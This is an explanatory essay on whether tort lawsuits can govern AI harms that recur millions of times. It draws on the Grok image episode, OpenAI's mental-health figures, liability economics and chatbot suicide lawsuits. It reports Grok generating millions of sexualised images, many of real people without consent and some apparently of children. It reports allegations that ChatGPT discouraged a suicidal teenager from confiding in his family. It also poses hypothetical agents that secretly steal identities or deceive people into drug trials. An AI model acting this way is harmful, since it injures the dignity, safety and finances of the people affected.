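# Can Case-by-Case Liability Govern AI Harms That Occur Millions of Times?

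## What is a high-volume AI harm, and what is case-by-case liability?

When one person wrongfully injures another, the law in most countries lets the victim sue for money. Under case-by-case liability, a court decides, for that victim alone, whether the defendant was at fault, whether the fault caused the injury and how large the loss is. This approach developed around events such as road accidents and botched operations, which hurt one person or a few people at a time. Generative AI systems, which produce text and images on request, can repeat one fault across millions of uses. A high-volume AI harm is one that a single such system causes, or helps its users cause, many thousands or millions of times.

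### The Grok images

A well-documented example began in late December 2025 on X, Elon Musk's social network. Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's AI company, xAI, has a public account there. Users can reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and the result appears in the same public thread. On 29 December X gave users a feature for editing real photos, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress women and children in photographs multiplied. In their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before.

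The Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in those nine days. Its reporters took the totals from Tweet Binder, a firm that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January, one to identify images of women and the other to identify sexual images, then checked a selection by eye. From this they estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million posts contained sexualised images of women.

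The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, based on a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images it made in that time. Using an AI tool, CCDH classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, and 101 as sexualised images that probably showed children, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up, those counts give 3,002,712 and 23,338. Sampling error alone could move the first total by about 1 per cent either way and the second by almost a fifth, so a fairer estimate of the number showing children is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes by the AI tool are a further source of error.

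The two headline totals are closer than they look, because The Times counted only women, over a shorter period, while CCDH counted men, women and children. The Independent reports that CCDH's figure for women alone was almost 2 million. CCDH also used a definition wide enough to include an ordinary beach picture. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the definition covered any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, as well as sexual poses and sexual fluids.

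Neither count measured consent, because both classified only the finished picture. CCDH did not examine the requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether Grok had undressed a real person or invented one from a text description, whether the original was already a swimsuit picture, or whether the person in it had agreed. A court would need these facts to tell a victim from someone with no claim. AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, came slightly closer to measuring consent by collecting 50,000 requests as well as 20,000 images between 25 December and 1 January. Its *Grok Unleashed* reports that 95 per cent of the mentions of Grok were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that most requesters were using someone else's photograph.

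xAI restricted the feature in two steps. On 8 January by the Times's dating, or 9 January by that of Engadget and The Independent, it limited image creation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop that account from editing real people into revealing clothing, whoever asked, and said it would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal, as Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reported. Grok's separate app and website stayed outside these limits, Conger and colleagues found a week later. Lawsuits against xAI, a ban in Minnesota and an inquiry by the British communications regulator, on which Ofcom (2026) gave an update in October, belong to the aftermath.

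The images also continued on X itself. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March 2026 and analysed 50,041 in which it had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of all those analysed, a user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had supplied it. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the requester wrote as the person in the picture. Excluding these lowers the share to 2.94 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that phrasing is weak evidence of consent or its absence, since they could not verify who was asking.

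The drop from 65 to 3 per cent does not measure the effect of the restrictions, because Fontana and colleagues counted explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, whereas CCDH counted everything that looked revealing. The later study also has no sample from before January for comparison, but it does show that the problem continued after two rounds of repair.

### Uses multiplied by the rate of failure

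The number of harms that a system produces is a simple product:

harms = uses × rate of failure

A failure that almost never happens in any one use can still happen often when the number of uses is very large. Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, make 1.5 billion images a week, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a second-hand summary of an interview with one of the company's product leads. If one image in a million injured somebody, there would be 1,500 injuries a week, or about 78,000 a year. An illustrator with the same failure rate who drew ten pictures a day for forty years would most likely retire without injuring anyone.

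Different illustrators make different mistakes, but every user of a chatbot relies on the same model, so a request that gets past the safeguards for one user will often do so for the next thousand. For the same reason, one repair can protect everyone at once. xAI's limit to paying subscribers cut the number of uses, while its measures of 14 January aimed to reduce the rate of failure.

OpenAI has published similar percentages for a much more serious problem. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so these percentages came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, the figures given in the Australian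 Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI now reports 1.2 billion weekly users. At the same percentages, that would be 1.8 million and 840,000 people every week, but the percentages may well have changed, and the user count can include one person several times, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

The shares are also uncertain because even a good detector raises many false alarms when a condition is rare. If a condition affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people, testing a million people will find at most 100 real cases and flag about 10,000 healthy people. OpenAI makes this point about its own measurements, and adds that some users appear in more than one category, so adding the two figures could count some users twice.

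More important for the law, these figures count people at risk. Many of them would have been in danger without ChatGPT, and some may have found help through it. To estimate how many were harmed, one would have to multiply by the share who received a bad response, and then by the share of that group whom the response led to injury. OpenAI has released partial evidence on the quality of responses. It estimated that an update to its model cut unsatisfactory responses about self-harm and suicide in live use by 65 per cent, but it didn't give the starting rate. On a test of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm, the new model met the company's standards 91 per cent of the time and its predecessor 77 per cent. OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9 per cent is not the everyday failure rate. A lawsuit over a suicide is likely to depend on whether a bad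 response changed what the person went on to do, and OpenAI's post gives no figure for how often that happened.

### Four kinds of harm

High-volume harms differ in how much each victim loses and whether the victim can discover the loss. Four kinds recur, and a legal remedy that works for one may be useless for another.

The first kind of high-volume harm is a small loss spread over many people. For example, a user might lose £20 because a chatbot gave a wrong answer about a refund deadline or a spare part. If a million people follow the same answer, they lose £20 million in total, but none of them loses enough to justify paying a lawyer to write even a first letter. Many will blame themselves or never notice the loss.

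The other extreme is serious injuries that occur in only a small share of uses. The main example is self-harm after long conversations with a chatbot. The loss is large enough for a family to sue over, and records of the conversations may survive. But it is hard to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, because a person in crisis usually has other troubles too, and each history is different.

Sexual images of real people injure dignity on a large scale. The victim may lose no money, and the harm is the exposure and humiliation. Someone has usually singled the victim out. In the study by Fontana and colleagues, 85.9 per cent of the confirmed conversations had one target. The researchers classed 22.7 per cent of the targets as private individuals, though the AI model that sorted people into public roles was right only about half the time. A private person may learn of an image late or never,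 and learning of it does not remove it. Engadget reported that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January, and that pictures could remain available at their direct addresses after the posts had gone.

The last kind is visible only in statistics. For example, a program that screens job applications might pass 50 of every 100 qualified men but only 45 of every 100 equally qualified women. Five women in each hundred would then lose a chance because of their sex. But the program would reject 55 women, and an even-handed program would also have rejected 50 of them. Each rejected woman could therefore show only a 1 in 11 chance that bias made the difference, even though the group was certainly harmed. A woman who saw only her own rejection would have no reason to suspect anything.

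The borders are not sharp. A wrong answer about a drug dose can kill, and a sexualised image can drive its victim to self-harm.

### What a claimant has to prove

Most claims over such injuries fall under tort law, the part of civil law that covers wrongs other than breaches of contract. Two branches of tort law matter most here.

Negligence is carelessness that causes harm, so a company is not negligent merely because its system hurt someone. The claimant (in American courts, the plaintiff) must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have, that this failure caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss of a kind the law recognises. What counts as reasonable care depends on how likely and serious the harm was and how burdensome a precaution would have been.

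Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. The defect may be a manufacturing error, a dangerous design or a missing warning. In principle, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. In practice, design claims are closer to negligence claims, because many American courts expect the claimant to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. Whether a chatbot or its output counts as a "product" is disputed.

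Under either branch she must prove causation, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's fault and that the link between the two is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. She must usually show that each fact is more likely than not. The rejected job applicant with her 1 in 11 chance cannot meet this standard, however strong the statistics, unless a special rule helps her, such as those in discrimination law.

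Damages are money that a court orders the defendant to pay. They cover measurable losses such as medical bills and lost wages, as well as pain and humiliation, which have no market price. American courts can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. A court can also issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. An injunction may matter more than money to the subject of a sexualised image.

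Lawyers commonly say tort law has two aims, compensation and deterrence. Compensation puts the victim, as far as money can, where she would have been without the wrong. Deterrence gives companies a reason to take care beforehand, because they expect to pay for the harm they cause. A policy can achieve one aim without the other. A government fund may compensate victims even though the company at fault pays nothing, and a fine may deter a company without compensating the people it harmed.

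Both aims depend on ex post liability, a duty to pay for or otherwise remedy harm, which courts enforce after the harm has happened. Case-by-case liability is the form in which the court decides fault, causation and loss separately for each victim. An ex ante rule, such as a speed limit, applies before any harm happens and whether or not anyone is later hurt.

### One lawsuit, from complaint to payment

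Suppose a woman in the United States finds a sexualised picture of herself that a stranger made with a chatbot. To sue, she needs a lawyer and a defendant who can pay. American lawyers often take injury claims for a share of the winnings, commonly about a third, so they turn down claims that are too small or too doubtful to be worth the work. The stranger may be anonymous or penniless, so her lawyer considers suing the company behind the chatbot.

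The lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the claimant tells the court what happened, which laws the defendant broke and what she wants. The company will usually respond with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law would give her no claim even if her account of the facts were true. Courts dismiss many novel claims at this stage, before anyone has looked at the evidence.

If her case survives, discovery follows. Each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other side's lawyers question its witnesses under oath. She can ask for the company's safety tests, its internal warnings and the logs of the request that produced her picture. The company can ask about her earlier photographs, her medical history and anything that might bear on consent or the size of her loss. Both sides hire experts. Discovery is normally the longest and most expensive stage. When it ends, either side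 may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial because no important fact is genuinely in dispute.

Most cases that get this far settle. The company pays an agreed sum, often on condition that the client stays silent, and admits nothing. Otherwise a jury, or sometimes a judge alone, decides on fault, causation and damages. The loser can appeal, which may add a year or more. If the client wins, the final judgment gives them a right to money, but the company or its insurer still has to pay it, and the lawyer deducts the fee and expenses before the client gets the rest.

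Her victory does little directly for the next woman. A settlement binds only those who sign it. A judgment may set a precedent on a point of law, and American courts sometimes hold a losing defendant to an earlier finding of fact, but the next claimant must still prove that the picture shows her, that she did not agree to it and how it harmed her. Some questions, such as how the company built the system and what it knew, have the same answer for everyone, but someone must take the time to answer the rest for each claimant. Some of the three million images in CCDH's estimate showed people who had consented or did not exist, so not every image would support a valid claim. But if even a third of them led to a claim, and a judge spent one hour on each, the work would occupy 500 judges for a year of 2,000 hours.

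## When do lawsuits make a company take enough care?

Without liability, much of the harm from a faulty AI system falls on people who had no say in how much the company spent on safety. Economists call this a negative externality, and liability is one way to make the company pay for it.

Nobody expects a company to prevent every harm at any price, so courts need some test of how much care is enough. Judge Learned Hand proposed the best-known one in 1947, in an American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Under the Hand formula, a party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

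B < P × L

A precaution that only lowers the risk is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Spending $1,000 to remove a 1 per cent risk of a $200,000 loss is worthwhile, since the expected loss is $2,000. If the loss were $50,000, the expected loss would be $500, and the same spending would be a waste.

The economist Steven Shavell has done much to turn this idea into a general theory of accident law. In *Liability for accidents*, Shavell (2008) describes a company that spends x on care and has a probability p(x) of causing harm h. Society does best when the total, x + p(x)h, is as small as possible. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Its own expected costs then equal that total, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if its care fell below the court's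 standard. If the court sets the standard at that same level, the company will meet it, because doing so costs less than paying damages.

Under strict liability a court needs to measure only the harm, but under negligence it must also work out how much care the company should have taken and how much it took. A company that takes enough care pays nothing under negligence for the accidents that still happen, so negligence gives it a reason to reduce the rate of failure but not the number of uses. Strict liability gives it a reason to reduce both, because it pays for every accident it causes.

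### A fix that society wants and the company may not

Suppose people use an AI system 1 billion times a week, and one use in every 100,000 causes a $2,000 loss. That makes 10,000 harms and $20 million in losses each week. The company could spend $5 million a week on a fix that prevents 90 per cent of these losses, or $18 million. Because the fix costs less than the losses it prevents, the company would be negligent under the Hand formula if it didn't make it.

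The company's decision depends on the share of the harm it expects to pay for. If that share is s, the fix saves the company $18 million × s, which exceeds $5 million only when s is above 5/18, or about 28 per cent.

| Share of the harm that the company pays for | Weekly cost without the fix | Weekly cost with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.0 million | $5.1 million |
| 28% | $5.6 million | $5.6 million |
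| 50% | $10.0 million | $6.0 million |
| 100% | $20.0 million | $7.0 million |

These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, the threshold falls to 25 per cent, because a company that had made the fix would owe nothing for the 1,000 harms that remained. It would avoid liability for the full $20 million rather than $18 million.

Either threshold is hard to reach. If half the victims notice their loss, a tenth of those make a claim and half of the claimants win, the company pays for 2.5 per cent of the harm. Fewer than a tenth may make a claim when each claim is worth $2,000, since a lawyer who takes a third earns $667 before expenses. Class actions, which join many such claims in one case, are the usual answer.

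### Shavell's four factors

Whether the share is likely to be high enough, and whether a regulator could do better, depends on the type of risk. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

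Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense when the company understands the risk better than any official could. An AI developer usually has the test results and usage logs, and knows what a fix would cost. Victims are often the first to know that harm has happened, and Shavell's 2008 survey counts this in favour of liability. Regulation has the advantage when the state has to work to find the harm.

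In suicide cases, a lawsuit can bring together important information from both sides. The family knows what happened and may have the conversations, while the company knows how it trained and tested the model. When a model gives a wrong answer about a refund deadline, the company sees the answer but not the loss, and the user may not connect the two. A rejected job applicant sees even less, because the bias appears only when someone compares thousands of applications, which an auditor is well suited to do. Journalists and non-profits estimated the number of Grok's images within weeks from public posts, so xAI's advantage over outsiders was that it knew how to stop them.

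The second factor is the ability to pay. A company with $1 billion can lose no more than $1 billion, so the threat of a $10 billion judgment deters it little more than the threat of a $1 billion one. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In the worked example, losses come to about $1 billion a year. The largest AI developers could pay that, but a small firm that built an app on someone else's model probably could not. Liability for thousands of deaths could bankrupt a larger company. In cases involving sexual images, the user who requested the image often has little money. The problem is smaller for biased hiring software, because the employers who use it can usually afford to pay damages for their own decisions.

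But for high-volume AI harms, liability's greatest weakness is probably that companies can escape being sued. Shavell gives the example of a precaution that costs a hundredth of the harm and is certain to prevent it. If suing costs more than the harm, no victim will sue, so the company will not take the precaution. The £20 loss from a chatbot's wrong answer is too small to be worth suing over. Many people in sexualised images cannot sue because they never learn that the images exist. Bereaved families are much more likely to sue, but they may fail to prove causation. Under ordinary tort rules, none of the rejected women in the earlier hiring example could prove it, so the company would pay nothing.

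The last factor is administrative cost. Shavell cites estimates that for every dollar a victim receives, the liability system uses up a dollar or more on expenses such as legal fees and the parties' time, so victims receive at most half of the total. Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that roughly 50 per cent of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Both figures for the liability system are old, since Ball's source appears to be a 2003 primer from the Congressional Budget Office and Shavell's is a book from 2004. They are also averages over all kinds of injury, and the victim's share would be far smaller for a $2,000 claim that went to court individually.

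Shavell concludes that the case for liability has to rest largely on the care it induces, because ordinary insurance can compensate victims much more cheaply. He also points out that liability costs money only after harm has happened, while regulators must inspect careful and careless companies alike. This saving matters most when accidents are rare. In the worked example, compensating all 10,000 victims at a dollar of expenses per dollar received would add $20 million a week in expenses, four times the price of the fix.

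Whether a claim is large enough to cover its legal costs varies among the four kinds of AI harm. Damages for a death can be large enough, but a refund is too small. Claims over sexual images fall in between because the award may be substantial, but someone has to decide separately for each person whether the image shows them and whether they consented. Proving bias in hiring requires expensive statistical analysis, though one analysis can be used for every applicant.

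Shavell concluded in 1983 that liability works well for the typical tort, while serious hazards to health and the environment call for regulation. Suicides after long chatbot conversations look most like the typical tort, because the victims' families know of the loss and have reason to sue. Small losses and biased hiring look more like pollution, which injures many people who cannot trace their share of the damage or afford to sue over it.

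### Multiplying the damages

If few victims receive payment, courts could make each payment larger. When a company has a probability q of paying for a harm h, damages of h/q raise its expected payment to h. A company that paid for one harm in 20 would owe 20 times the loss each time. In the worked example, each of the 500 successful victims would receive $40,000, for a total of $20 million. The company would already find the fix worthwhile at about $11,100 per victim.

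In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

American courts, however, generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. The law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that claimants will seldom be able to prove either in AI cases. A company that tested its system and still missed a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses may have been neither malicious nor reckless. Judges also worry that punitive damages many times larger than the compensation violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The punitive part of the $40,000 award would be 19 times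 the compensation.

One exception also came in 2003, when a federal appeals court upheld $186,000 in punitive damages for each of two motel guests bitten by bedbugs, on top of $5,000 in compensation. The court reasoned partly that someone who gets away with half of his wrongs should pay double for the other half. But the motel had known about the bedbugs and kept renting out rooms, so the guests could also meet the usual test.

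Even a willing court would struggle to estimate q, since nobody counts the victims who never come forward. If the estimate is too low, damages will be too high and companies may become overcautious, particularly if courts also make mistakes about who was negligent. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) shows that the best penalty may be lower or higher than the simple formula gives, depending on how the legal system sets penalties. Even with a multiplier, 9,500 victims still receive no payment.

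Weil would also use punitive damages to deter companies from risking catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. Suppose an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that disaster is $2 billion, so Weil would award each of the 100 victims $20 million in punitive damages. This would charge the company for a disaster that did not happen, whereas the usual multiplier corrects for harms that happened but went uncompensated. Juries would have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster, which Weil concedes is a formidable difficulty.

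### Legal costs and lost customers

Damages are only part of what a lawsuit costs a company, so counting them alone understates the pressure to take care. If the company that pays for 5 per cent of the harm at ordinary damages also spent about $9,100 defending each of those 500 claims, the fix would pay for itself. A contested lawsuit can easily cost that much. But few people would start one over $2,000, so defence costs do more to prevent serious injuries than small losses. They are also a crude incentive, because a company has to answer groundless claims as well as good ones and may withdraw a useful feature just to avoid the expense.

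Bad publicity can make a company take more care even when nobody sues. In Shavell's analysis, customers who understood a product's risks perfectly would pay less for a dangerous one, so the manufacturer would take enough care without any liability. Customers who never trace their losses to a chatbot cannot put this pressure on its maker. Weil (2025) stresses in *The case for AI liability* that people who are not customers cannot do so either. The women in Grok's pictures were often in this position, because the customer was the person who asked for the image.

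Still, 16 days after launching the editing feature, X announced its measures against using it to undress real people, far sooner than any trial could have finished. By then it faced a public outcry, regulators and the prospect of lawsuits, so we cannot tell from this episode how much each contributed.

### When jurors blame the machine

The amount a company pays also depends on how jurors divide the fault. In many American states, a defendant pays only for its own share, and the victim's share reduces her compensation. Because an AI system cannot be a defendant, jurors must assign any fault they see in the machine to a person or a company.

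Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people reassign the fault they first place on an AI system. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the loss of business data. Participants first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that ran the AI system, the user and the system itself. The researchers then told them the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

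Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. They and a few others blamed the system in 97 judgments. In 71 of these (73 per cent), part of the system's fault then moved to someone other than the company. That part went to the user alone in 31 cases, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17.

In the 73 per cent figure, any such movement counts as a departure from a rule that the company should absorb all of its system's blame. Three participants each began by assigning 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. One moved the system's 15 points to the company, raising its share to 55. Another enlarged the other three shares in proportion, which gave the company 47. The third cut the company's share to 30 and raised the victim's to 25 and the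 user's to 45. If enlarging the shares in proportion counts as neutral, only the third participant shifted blame away from the company. On that measure, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 per cent.

Such differences could decide whether the company makes the fix in the worked example. If the company paid only its own share, and that share was 55 per cent, about 51 per cent of all victims would have to win before the fix saved it money. If its share was 47 per cent, 59 per cent would have to win, and if it was 30 per cent, almost 93 per cent would.

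The experiment is weaker evidence about real trials. Participants heard no arguments from lawyers and did not discuss the case with other jurors. Everyone went through the same two steps, so there was no comparison group to show how many people would have changed their answers anyway. In two of the four stories, the company had done nothing to cause the harm, so participants who did not blame it may simply have followed the facts.

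Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless companies and careless users, which would let the victim collect the whole award from either one. A company with money would then have to pay the share of a user who had none. The rule would not help when jurors shifted blame to the victim, because her own share would still reduce the award.

Jurors might respond to such a rule by inventing a little fault to make the company with money liable. The last stage of the experiment tested four rules under which a small difference in percentages can greatly change the payout. Only 10 of 258 judgments (3.9 per cent) crossed the critical percentage after participants learned of one of these rules, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 per cent) in a group that learned only of gradual rules. A pooled analysis found a small shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour.

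### Should tort be the main tool?

Weil wants liability at the centre of AI policy, with regulation in a supporting role. A major advantage of liability is that it needs no prior agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Legislators have to settle that question before they can write a safety rule, and experts disagree enormously about AI risks. Under liability, a developer who thinks the danger is tiny can go ahead, and will pay if that judgment proves wrong. The advantage is greatest for harms nobody has thought of yet, and much smaller for sexualised images of children, where there is little disagreement.

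Lawsuits can also reveal hidden facts. Through discovery, one bereaved family may obtain safety tests and internal warnings that bear on millions of other conversations. Ball replies that courts dismiss most tort cases or the parties settle them, so very few produce findings of fact or a precedent. His point is fair about trials, but it gives too little weight to lawsuits that settle after the company has handed over its documents. Whether anyone else can see those documents depends on the settlement terms and the court's orders.

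The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their systems. A company that measures its failure rate creates a document that a claimant's lawyer will later ask for, so the power to demand records can lead companies to create fewer of them. This matters because the public depends heavily on these same companies to discover what can go wrong. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some ways perverse, and calls for regulators or independent experts to check that developers are looking for risks.

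Within tort law, however, Ramakrishnan disagrees more sharply with Weil and defends negligence. Weil favours strict liability because courts ask too narrow a question about care. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts likewise to ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have released the system at all. Strict liability would also reward a company for inventing precautions that no court yet expects.

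Ramakrishnan answers that negligence takes better account of benefits to outsiders. An AI system may help many people who pay its developer nothing, so a developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may do too little of something useful. Weil would reward those benefits directly, through grants or tax credits. *Liability law and uncertainty spreading* (Franzoni, 2015) also gives negligence some support. In its model, negligence is the better rule when harms are correlated and victims are numerous, as they are when one AI model repeats the same fault many times. Strict liability would put the whole uncertain total on a single company. But the paper is about who should bear uncertain losses, and a rule that spreads losses well may still leave the company with too little reason to prevent them.

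In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Ramakrishnan would extend negligence to economic and emotional injuries when a model's behavior resembles seriously wrongful human conduct. Negligence law often doesn't compensate such injuries on their own, so the change could help the subjects of sexual images and some people who lose money. He would also let a claimant reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a system has clearly malfunctioned. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill aimed at a similar gap. If a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable business and it secretly steals people's identities, the victims may be unable to name any precaution the developer missed. The bill would make the developer liable if a human who did the same thing would be liable, provided that neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended or could have foreseen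 the conduct.

Ball objects to using tort law to make developers pay when their customers misuse AI. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and Ball thinks AI will become as basic to the economy as the telephone. Courts usually ask whether a harm was foreseeable, but almost any human wrong is a foreseeable use of general intelligence. Ball would therefore let developers opt in to supervision by government-licensed private bodies in return for protection from tort claims over misuse.

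The comparison with telephones is weakest for Grok's pictures. A telephone company carries whatever its customers say, but Grok produced the pictures itself, and xAI could change what it produces. Ball's objection also barely applies to wrong answers and biased hiring software, where the user usually hasn't misused anything. Ball accepts that it would be unjust to leave everything to the police and the courts after the event. If AI agents helped criminals commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the authorities would have to pursue each one, while the developer would have little reason to prevent the next 10,000.

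Weil accepts that tort law cannot reach some harms, such as political disinformation, and that some direct regulation may be necessary. In 1990, Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson gave an influential account of how to combine liability with regulation. They argued that under negligence alone, a company cannot be sure what standard of care a court will apply, so it may take too little care or too much. A minimum standard set in advance can correct the shortfall. The regulator can set this minimum lower than it would if regulation stood alone, because the threat of liability still encourages companies to take more care than the minimum requires. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell also finds that using both is generally best, but his reason is that regulators know too little about the risks and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

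In the worked example, a rule requiring the $5 million fix would prevent 9,000 harms a week even if no victim ever sued. Another 1,000 would remain, at a cost of $2 million, and the regulator might not know how to prevent them. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that a company that meets a safety standard should in some situations face lower penalties, and in others no tort liability at all, because the risk of litigation can discourage valuable innovation. If compliance ended liability here, the company would save the cost of lawsuits over the remaining 1,000 harms but lose its legal reason to look for a way to prevent them.

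## What have lawsuits over generative AI achieved so far?

Whether liability makes AI companies careful depends on how many victims sue, how long they wait and how often they win. In October 2024, American families began suing over harmful conversations with chatbots. Two years later, *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gave an unofficial count of around 80 suits against OpenAI from injured people, bereaved families and states. The count is rough and includes a state complaint that appears to be against a different company, Character.AI. In June 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) had put the number at more than 20. The total has probably grown fast, though the two writers may have counted differently.

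Even 80 is small compared with the 1.2 million people a week whose conversations, by OpenAI's estimate, showed signs of suicidal planning. If ChatGPT injured only one in 10,000 of them, a single week would have produced 120 valid claims, 40 more than the whole count. Copyright owners have done better, but they could more easily prove who had lost what. Notably, Anthropic agreed to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion.

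### Suits over self-harm and delusions

Megan Garcia filed the first of the chatbot suits on 22 October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. She sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. She argued that they had designed the app carelessly and left children without protection.

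In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She treated the app as a product where Garcia objected to its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than to the ideas the characters expressed. The distinction matters because product liability law has traditionally covered defective goods, not the content of books or films. It is also hard to apply, since a chatbot's design largely determines what it writes. Conway declined, at that stage, to hold that the characters' words were speech under the First Amendment, which protects free expression. She was ruling only on a motion to dismiss, and her rulings do not bind other courts.

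A jury was due to hear the case in November 2026. In January 2026, less than 15 months after Garcia sued, the defendants agreed to settle with her and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York, on undisclosed terms. That was quick for American litigation, but no court decided whether the app had caused a death.

Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first such suit against OpenAI on 26 August 2025, in a state court in San Francisco, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide with him at length and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide for years before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around the safeguards. These points all depend on Adam's history, so a ruling on them would settle little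 in other people's cases.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three from people who blamed ChatGPT for their delusions. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group that represents many of the claimants, announced another three. Lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, say he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If they prove this, OpenAI will not have the kind of alternative explanation it offered in the Raine case. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who survived, say that months of conversation with ChatGPT brought on psychosis. So far these are only the claimants' accounts.

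California's courts have gathered many of the cases into one coordinated proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, so that one judge can manage the questions they share, such as how OpenAI designed and tested its model GPT-4o. Almost 14 months after the Raines sued, lawyers still expected to add new cases to the proceeding.

### Section 230 and false statements

An American website that hosts someone's defamatory post is usually safe from a lawsuit over it, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The maker of a chatbot has a weaker claim to this protection, because the chatbot composes its own text and images, and the law gives no immunity for material that a company helped to create. The company can reply that the material would not exist without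 the user's request. xAI similarly says that users, not the company, generated Grok's images (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*).

Whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies is less settled than Stan suggests in saying that courts have rejected the defence. The best-known decision on chatbot harm, by Judge Conway, did not address the question because Character.AI had not relied on Section 230 in its motion. A company that loses the argument before a trial judge can usually raise it again on appeal.

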